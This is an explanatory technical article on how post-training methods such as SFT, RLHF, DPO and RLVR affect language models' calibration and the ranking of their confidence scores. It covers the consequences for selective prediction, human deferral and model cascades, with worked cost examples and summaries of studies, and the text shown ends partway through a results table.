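# How post-training changes language models' confidence signals, and what deferral and escalation systems lose

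## How a confidence score decides who answers

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is likely to get right and passes on the others. The system computes a confidence score for each answer and releases the answer if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a person or another model takes the case. The idea is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970, and names medical diagnosis and engineering as fields where a wrong prediction can do serious damage.

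The old scheme has many new uses with language models. A clinic can let a model sort incoming cases and send the doubtful ones to a doctor, and a company can let a small model answer most questions and pass the rest to a large one. These systems are only as good as the confidence score, which is sensitive to how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. GPT-4's answer probabilities matched its accuracy closely before preference training and much less closely afterwards, and one content moderation system lost its signal for likely errors when its model was upgraded.

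### One rule for people, larger models and longer reasoning

Passing a case on is deferral. When the receiver is more capable or has more authority, such as a specialist or a larger model, the deferral is also an escalation. With s(x) for the score on case x and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

answer if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise defer.

Human triage and model cascades differ only in who receives the deferred case. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers first and passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one, which may apply its own threshold. A case can also go back to the same model for more computation. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly and switch to written-out reasoning only when confidence in the direct answer was low. With the best confidence signal for each model, GPT-OSS-20B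 and Qwen3-32B matched the accuracy of always reasoning while using reasoning roughly 30 to 40 percent less often.

A system can also decide to hand off a question partway through answering it. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that estimates at every step the chance that the finished answer will be correct, and stops the model when the estimate drops below a fixed threshold. The threshold represents the value of the fallback, whether a human expert or a stronger model. On olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 scores 16 percent unaided. With the rule, it reached 64 percent accuracy on the 10 percent of problems it was allowed to finish.

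### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a review costs 4 units, an error that nobody catches costs 100, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the model's answer is right with probability p, releasing it costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. Sending it to review costs 4 whatever p is. Releasing is at least as cheap when

100 × (1 − p) ≤ 4, that is, when p ≥ 0.96.

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its usual form, where the error cost is 1, the rejection cost is c, and a prediction is rejected when its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. If a review costs 4 units, reducing the error cost from 100 units to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.80.

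*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) applies the same arithmetic to exam scoring. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). At t = 0.96, a mistake loses 24 points. The review example has the same 24-to-1 ratio, since releasing a right answer instead of reviewing it saves 4 units and releasing a wrong one loses 96.

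The calculation assumes that review always catches the error. A reviewer who gets one case in a hundred wrong raises the cost of deferral to 5 and lowers the threshold to 0.95. The threshold can change much more in a cascade, where a small model defers to a larger one. If the larger model is right with probability q and costs k units to run, the small model should answer when p ≥ q − k/100. Hard questions are often hard for both models, and deferring gains nothing when the small model has a 70 percent chance of being right and the large one would do no better.

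Many operators cannot quantify the cost of an error. They can instead set a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the number of cases reviewers can handle and minimise errors among the rest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these versions of the problem and Chow's all have the same kind of solution. The system accepts cases whose expected error is below a cut-off, rejects those above it, and where necessary randomises at the cut-off. Any score that ranks cases correctly by expected error is enough to build this rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes a related point about Chow's rule. With a rejection cost of 0.2, a system only needs to establish that a label's probability exceeds 0.8, so it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

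Calculating the threshold directly from the costs is more demanding because it requires true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues consider Chow's rule inappropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they always are with language models. They prefer to set the threshold using error rates the operator has measured at different cut-offs.

### Measuring the trade

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers without deferring, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If 400 of 1,000 cases pass the threshold and 8 of the 400 answers are wrong, coverage is 40 percent and selective risk is 2 percent. If the score is useful, raising the threshold lowers both coverage and selective risk.

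The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under it, AURC, is a common summary, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes AURC by sorting the cases from most to least confident, taking the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on down the list, and averaging those rates.

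The model's accuracy limits how well any confidence score can work. If the model is right on a fraction a of all cases, a perfect score would allow coverage up to a with no errors. At a higher coverage c, the best possible accuracy is a/c. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) judges real systems by their distance from this ideal.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: among answers with a score of 0.7, 70 percent are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from it. An analyst sorts the n answers into bins by score and computes

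ECE = Σ (answers in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It rewards both good calibration and scores that separate likely successes from likely failures. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore points out that a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration.

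Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC:

AUROC = P(a random right answer outscores a random wrong one) + ½ P(the two tie).

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect. Doubling every score, or squaring every positive score, doesn't change AUROC because the order stays the same.

AUROC averages over all pairs of answers, while a threshold of 0.96 depends on the very top of the ranking. A model can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss a strict target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) documents this problem with scores based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's possible answers are. Some wrong answers had very low entropy. As a result, for Ministral 8B on the BioASQ biomedical questions, tightening the threshold could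 not bring risk down to a strict target at any useful coverage.

### Signals a pipeline can read

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Token probability is the confidence signal that takes the least extra compute, because generating the answer already produces it. One common form is perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p) over the T tokens of the answer, where a high value means low confidence. Another is the difference in probability between the two most probable options. A variant called P(True) needs a second pass, in which the system prompts the model to label its own answer (A) true or (B) false and uses the probability of "A" as the score.

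All of these require access to the probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has but customers of a commercial model get only if the provider allows it. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) shows how to request the 20 most likely tokens and their log probabilities through OpenAI's interface. In classification with fixed labels, a calibrated probability for the top label is the best score, as Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. But free text, such as an image caption, can be correct in many wordings, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to whether its content is right.

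Measuring agreement among samples avoids the wording problem and needs only the text. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and checks how often the answers agree. For short answers, it can count how often the most common one appears, a method called self-consistency. For longer ones, semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and computes −Σ p(g) log p(g), where p(g) is the probability share of group g. The result is zero when every sample means the same thing.

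Sampling five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, plus the work of comparing them, and the resulting confidence signal can be little better than one from a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different signals predicted which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. On a scale where 1 is perfect, self-consistency over five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy scored 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76.

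Stated confidence is a level the model writes out, such as a number between 0 and 1 after the answer. It takes a few extra tokens and works through any chat interface. It is also coarse. If a model uses only a few round numbers, many cases get the same score, and the operator has few places to set a threshold.

The model can also refuse, by writing "I don't know" or by choosing to delegate before it attempts an answer. This requires access only to the model's text and no external threshold, and a refusal is usually shorter than an answer. But the cut-off is internal to the model, so the operator cannot adjust it directly. The operator can regain control by stating a confidence target in the prompt, provided the model responds to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to respond to such targets, after an earlier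 attempt by Wu and colleagues failed to make models behave differently for different targets.

None of these signals is reliably the best, so an operator who changes models has to test the signal again. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' reasoning experiments, margin and perplexity beat random selection for GPT-OSS-20B, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) worked best, and margin and perplexity scores bunched into ranges too narrow to separate the cases.

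### What each training stage rewards

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a problem solver, and each post-training method rewards something different.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of learning on example answers. It minimises −Σ log p(example answer | prompt), so the loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the exact tokens of the examples. If the examples answer every question in an assured tone, copying that tone lowers the loss even on questions the model could not have answered itself.

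Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts what people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Because the reward is based on approval, training rewards confident answers where raters like them, whether or not the answers are right.

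Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. For each answer, let d be the log of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. DPO minimises −log σ(β × (d of the preferred answer − d of the rejected one)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β scales the difference. This loss falls as the preferred answer's d rises relative to the rejected one's, but it doesn't tie either answer's probability to its chance of being correct.

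Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage of (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation. Neither formula includes the model's confidence. An abstention earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If, as far as the model can tell, one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has 40, the next-token loss used in pre-training is lowest when the model gives them those probabilities, but the RLVR reward is highest when it always gives the first answer.

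### Lost calibration and lost discrimination

Post-training can damage a score in two ways, only one of which is easy to repair. The table below shows 1,000 invented cases in groups of 200. To isolate the effect, the model's answers stay the same and only the scores change.

| Group of 200 cases | Right answers | Original score | Shifted score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 198 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
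| B | 194 | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| C | 180 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| D | 160 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| E | 120 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With the original scores and the threshold of 0.96, the system releases groups A and B. Eight of those 400 answers are wrong. Errors cost 800 and reviews cost 2,400, for a total of 3,200. Reviewing everything would cost 4,000.

The shifted scores are too high, so the same threshold lets through groups A to D, with 68 errors, and the cost rises to 7,600. But the scores still rank the groups in the same order, so raising the threshold to 0.99 lets through exactly the original 400 cases and brings the cost back to 3,200.

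With the flat scores, the old threshold releases all 1,000 answers, including 148 errors, at a cost of 14,800. Any threshold above 0.97 sends every answer to review, at a cost of 4,000. No threshold releases some answers and reviews the rest. Choosing which answers to release at random would not help, since an average answer costs 14.8 to release and 4 to review. The operator's best option is therefore to review every answer and give up automation.

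| | Original | Shifted | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cost at threshold 0.96 | 3,200 | 7,600 | 14,800 |
| Lowest cost at any threshold | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4,000 |

The shifted and flat scores have almost the same ECE, so an operator who tracks only ECE cannot tell which failure is repairable. Lowering every flat score to 0.852, the model's overall accuracy, would bring ECE to zero but send every case to review. Luo and colleagues make the strong general claim that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction.

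Rabanser and Papernot show formally that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted cases at any given coverage unchanged, while one that merges different scores into the same value makes the choice among the tied cases effectively random. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, reduced ECE but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and reduced the distance more. The main experiments used images and synthetic data, but the argument about order applies to any score.

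Even the easy repair, finding a new threshold, requires fresh cases with known answers. Setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of recent scores, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues do for streams of incoming questions, keeps coverage steady without labels when the scale shifts. If the scores have gone nearly flat, however, this method still sends the usual number of cases to review but picks them almost at random, and the problem doesn't show up in the reviewers' workload.

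In practice, confidence signals sometimes clearly lose the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), 20 models answered 524 test items and chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Using these choices to select answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 92.7 percent on all items to 98.7 percent on the most confident 30 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 94.3 percent of the answers it kept and 94.4 percent of those it withdrew, although it withdrew only about 18, too few for a firm comparison. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 25.3 percent of the answers it kept and 98.6 percent of those it withdrew. Its signal still carries information, since reversing the score would rank the answers well. The reversal may come more from how the model interpreted the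 question than from a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

More often, the ranking carries some information, but not much. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a study of models that translate questions into database queries, no threshold on self-consistency met a target risk of 20, 30 or 40 percent. Combining self-consistency with other signals let the system answer 58 percent of questions at 38 percent risk, but only 9 percent at 14 percent risk.

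The loss can also be confined to one signal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores from the same Qwen-7B model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At a 10 percent error rate, the system could answer 0.9 percent of the questions using average token log-probability and 46.3 percent when the model was asked to verify its own answers. Self-verification had a smaller advantage on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. With 80 percent of questions answered, the error rate was 44.4 percent using average token log-probability, 39.5 percent using self-verification, and 37.5 percent using the summed log-probability of the answer.

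Refusals can fail in the same way. Yang and colleagues used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B to choose between solving a mathematics problem and delegating it. The model chose to solve 82.4 percent of the problems, close to the 81.8 percent it was able to solve, yet only 79.0 percent of its individual choices were correct. Training the same choice with RLVR, using a reward for correct decisions, raised the share of correct choices to 87.8 percent.

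## GPT-4's answer probabilities before and after preference training

In March 2023, OpenAI published two calibration plots for GPT-4, one for the pre-trained model and one for the model after post-training. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but researchers still cite the plots as evidence that post-training damages calibration. Later experiments examined questions the plots left open.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a calibration test on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI treated the probability of each letter, A, B, C or D, as the model's confidence in that option. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, about ten times as high. The post-trained model's plot is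 labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

Preference training made GPT-4's answer probabilities less reliable without causing a general loss of accuracy. OpenAI also tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training, and the two versions did equally well on average.

An ECE of 0.074 looks small, partly because the test counts all four options and not just the chosen one. Suppose a model always puts its entire probability on one letter and is right 86 percent of the time, roughly GPT-4's score on the full benchmark. The chosen letters make up a quarter of the options and miss by 0.14. The other options have a probability of zero but turn out to be right 4.7 percent of the time. The ECE is

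0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.047 = 0.07.

A model that was totally confident in every answer would score about as well as GPT-4 did after post-training, even though its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to defer. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 lost calibration, but OpenAI did not report AUROC alongside them, so it is unclear whether the model also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

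OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It disclosed that it used RLHF and that classifiers built from GPT-4 supplied an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but outsiders could not tell which part of post-training had worsened the model's calibration. The caption describes the test questions only as a subset of MMLU.

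Eight months earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had described the same problem in a different model. That model, trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, looked very miscalibrated. Dividing its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, by a "temperature" of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. The experiment was quick, and the paper cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

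GPT-4's probabilities were still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5's. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time. Even GPT-4's three-point gap matters at a strict threshold. If a review costs 4 units and an error costs 100, as in the earlier example, releasing those GPT-4 answers costs an average of 7 units each, compared with 4 for reviewing them.

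### Why next-token training tends to calibrate

Pre-training doesn't measure calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain it as a by-product of the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, adding up all the ways of wording it, but the answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Looking only at whether the right answer is the favourite or something else, the average loss (with natural logarithms) is

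−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6 on all these questions, the loss would be

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673.

The model can make this improvement without learning anything new about any particular question. It only has to multiply the probability of every wording of its most likely answer by about 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Because the change is so simple, training that keeps reducing the loss should produce it, and this kind of gain remains available until confidence matches accuracy.

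Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them. They also proved an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly. They assume that training finds these adjustments, which they consider plausible and have partial theoretical support for.

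The argument also requires that a model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, though not which answer is correct. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simpler version of the argument. It compares the total probability a model assigns to all texts above a certain probability threshold with those texts' actual share of the training distribution. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A match between the two is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also achieve it.

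The same work shows that a calibrated model can still make many mistakes. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. If its answers were calibrated, its confidence would reflect that error rate, and a deferral system could use a confidence threshold to send the doubtful birthdays elsewhere.

Reward maximisation has no built-in correction of this kind, and a simple right-or-wrong reward favours certainty. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens this effect. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns one more unit of reward than the second, and β is 0.5. The first answer's probability rises to about 0.92,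 whether or not it is right 92 percent of the time.

This formula also helps explain why a single temperature sometimes restores calibration. If the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, training raises all the probabilities to the same power, which a single temperature can reverse. If the reward depends on something else, such as an assured tone, the distortion can differ from question to question, and then no single temperature will reverse it. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but does not rule it out.

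### Testing the theory on base and chat models

GPT-4's test used one-letter answers, so a single token's probability could serve as the confidence score. To test free-text answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model to extract and compare the answers where simple text matching wasn't enough. The share of samples in the largest group was the model's confidence, and the model counted as right if that group matched the reference answer. If 35 of the 50 samples mean "Paris", for example, the confidence is 0.7. They call a model semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 0.7.

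The study included over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions. The four question sets were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions. The models answered with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

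Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Asking for a full sentence made little difference, although it gives the model many more ways to word the same answer. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

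Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the next-token loss and DPO does not. But the DPO stage also trains on different data, so we can't tell from this one lineage how much of the miscalibration came from the loss and how much from the data.

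SFT doesn't always preserve calibration either. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured ECE on TriviaQA for models trained to reason at length and for their non-reasoning counterparts. Two models whose reasoning training consisted only of SFT had ECEs of 0.183 and 0.127, 0.073 and 0.015 higher than their counterparts'. A model whose reasoning training consisted only of reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its counterpart's. Models that had SFT followed by reinforcement learning were better calibrated than their counterparts. The SFT results are consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, because long worked solutions differ from trivia questions. The theory also allows for the improvement in models that had both kinds of training, but doesn't explain it.

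### Step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration without any post-training

The theory also predicts that the condition for calibration usually fails when a model works through a hard problem step by step, because the model cannot predict its final answer from the question alone. This applies even to a base model trained only on the next-token loss.

The experiments confirmed this. On both mathematics sets, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models had a smoothed ECE between 0.017 and 0.031 for direct answers and about 0.20 with reasoning.

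With reasoning, the base models were unexpectedly underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. If 30 attempts agree and the other 20 give various answers, the confidence is 0.6, although the chance that the most common answer is right may be close to 1. Post-trained models with reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

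Underconfidence causes a different problem for an operator than overconfidence does. With a threshold of 0.96, the system would send most of those correct GSM8K answers to review, so selective risk would stay low but coverage would collapse. A lower threshold would recover the coverage on GSM8K, but it could also let through many errors on the harder problems, where the post-trained models are overconfident. A single threshold may therefore not work for an operator with a mix of easy and hard problems.

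Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to predict the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions from the question alone. Where the adapter predicted well, the original model was well calibrated. The poor predictions and large calibration errors came from the reasoning runs and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Because the adapter learns only from the model's own samples, this method can check where calibration is likely to hold without an answer key.

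The results cover four question sets, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on some others. On TruthfulQA, for instance, a model trained on human text may confidently repeat common misconceptions. Their confidence measure also uses 50 samples per question, which is a lot of computation for a system meant to save it.

### Reward models prefer confident wording

The theory explains why reward-based training might fail to keep a model calibrated, but not why models so often overstate their confidence when they express it in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced that tendency to the reward models.

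The first experiment compared SFT models with later versions trained by PPO or DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a broad range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

To test whether the reward itself was responsible, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers, one preferred ("chosen") and one rejected, from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. They added random confidence ratings to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. In some comparisons, the two answers differed only in the rating. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model used for PPO, and Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that can act as a reward model because DPO training makes its probabilities an implicit measure of reward.

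| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings: share preferring the chosen answer | 92% | 75% |
| Same chosen answer twice: share preferring high confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected answer twice: share preferring high confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence against rejected answer with high: share preferring the rejected answer | 59% | 36% |

A reward model that encouraged honest confidence ratings would score a bad answer higher when its rating was low. ArmoRM scored the same rejected answer higher with a high rating in 2,598 cases and with a low rating in 374. Without ratings, ArmoRM scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in 8 percent of pairs. That share rose to 59 percent when the rejected answer had a high rating and the chosen answer had a low one. Tulu-2-DPO had a much weaker bias toward high ratings.

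A model trained against ArmoRM's scores can therefore get a higher reward by raising its stated confidence on nearly any answer, right or wrong. If it learns to write "10" every time, the rating no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers in RewardBench lost for reasons other than factual error, but the bias applies to wrong answers too. Leng and colleagues also found evidence that the bias matters in training. They fine-tuned a reward model to prefer low confidence ratings on rejected answers and used it for PPO on Llama3-8B, which reduced ECE on GSM8K by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO.

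This experiment concerns stated confidence, so it cannot by itself explain what happened to GPT-4's token probabilities. Post-training can damage the two signals to different degrees, and stated confidence can still be the better one despite its known bias. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on three datasets and found that their stated confidence was generally better calibrated than their probabilities. The method asked for several candidate answers before the confidence rating and then rescaled the ratings, which often cut ECE by more than half.

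The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. It also attributes models' tendency to adjust their confidence to agree with users to RLHF. It argues more broadly that developers damage calibration because they rarely measure it. This lack of measurement may explain why the problem persists, but the experiments on losses and rewards are better evidence of how it arises.

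### Chat models can still rank multiple-choice answers

GPT-4's plots did not show whether post-training had destroyed the ranking of answers by probability or only shifted the scale of the probabilities. The broadest early evidence comes from Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two prompt wordings and almost 600,000 prompts in all. Their confidence score was the probability of the letter the model chose.

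The scores were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. However, the more accurate models' scores were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Across the 14 models, average AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. The table below shows six of the models. The last two columns come from a second test, in which a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. For each model, Plaut and colleagues chose the abstention threshold that worked best on 20 questions with known answers.

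| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Points per 100 questions, always answering | Points per 100 questions, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

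Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo are about equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks its answers better and gains 25 points from the threshold, compared with Mixtral's 9. Llama 3 8B also ranks its answers better than Mixtral despite being less accurate, so the overall trend does not reliably predict how an individual model will perform. Falcon 7B gains the most, despite having almost no ability to rank its answers. It loses so many points by answering that it scores better when it abstains on nearly every question, which an operator could arrange without a confidence score.

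AUROC also depended on the question set. It averaged only 0.579 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other sets. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777.

The models that rank well pose the same problem for a deferral system as the shifted scores in the earlier example. A threshold calculated from costs lets through too many errors, but one set on cases with known answers can still work.

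Twenty cases were enough for Plaut and colleagues because their scoring was lenient. With 2 points off for a mistake, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A strict limit on the error rate requires far more evidence. Even if all 20 released answers are correct, the model's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. To establish with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 4 percent, an operator needs at least 74 released answers without an error, at a threshold fixed beforehand.

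Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their experiments are better evidence that the information survives than that fine-tuning distorts it, because they tested only chat models and not the base models behind them. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities retained a great deal of information, with an AUROC of 0.855, but this score doesn't show how much the base model had. The test also used single-letter answers, so the result may not carry over to open questions, where a model can be confidently wrong in many more ways.

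Later work supports the distinction between scale and ranking and adds some limits. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven models with a formula that stretches and shifts their scores without changing the order. For the four models not trained for the task, calibration error fell by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9. No model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003, as expected. The size of the fall in calibration error is more informative, because it shows that most of the error came from the scale. The recalibration used labelled data from the same task, so it is an estimate of what recalibration could achieve, not a method ready for deployment.

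Different stages of post-training can also affect the ranking differently. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own outputs. Calibration patterns on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, depended on the stage. Alongside AUROC, the study used the prediction-rejection ratio, which averages accuracy over all levels of coverage and scales the result so that 0 is random selection and 1 is a perfect ranking. A negative value means that deferring randomly chosen cases would work better.

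Rankings can also fail because of ties, and AUROC gives half credit for each tie. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts only the pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. Suppose 80 percent of the pairs tie at full confidence and the right answer scores higher in the rest. AUROC is then 0.6, which might look like a weak but usable signal, while the stricter measure is 0.2. If most of the errors are among the tied answers, the system must either release those errors or defer every answer given at full confidence.

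## Confident factual errors in five pairs of base and instruct models

Plaut and colleagues showed that chat models can still rank their answers, but measuring what post-training removed also requires testing the base models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their developers' instruct versions, which are post-trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families and had 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA.

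A wrong answer counted as a confident error if its confidence score passed a threshold of 0.95. The score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 scores 0.96 and passes.

### What passes a threshold of 0.95

| Model | Base: answers passed | Base: share wrong | Instruct: answers passed | Instruct: share wrong |
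|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
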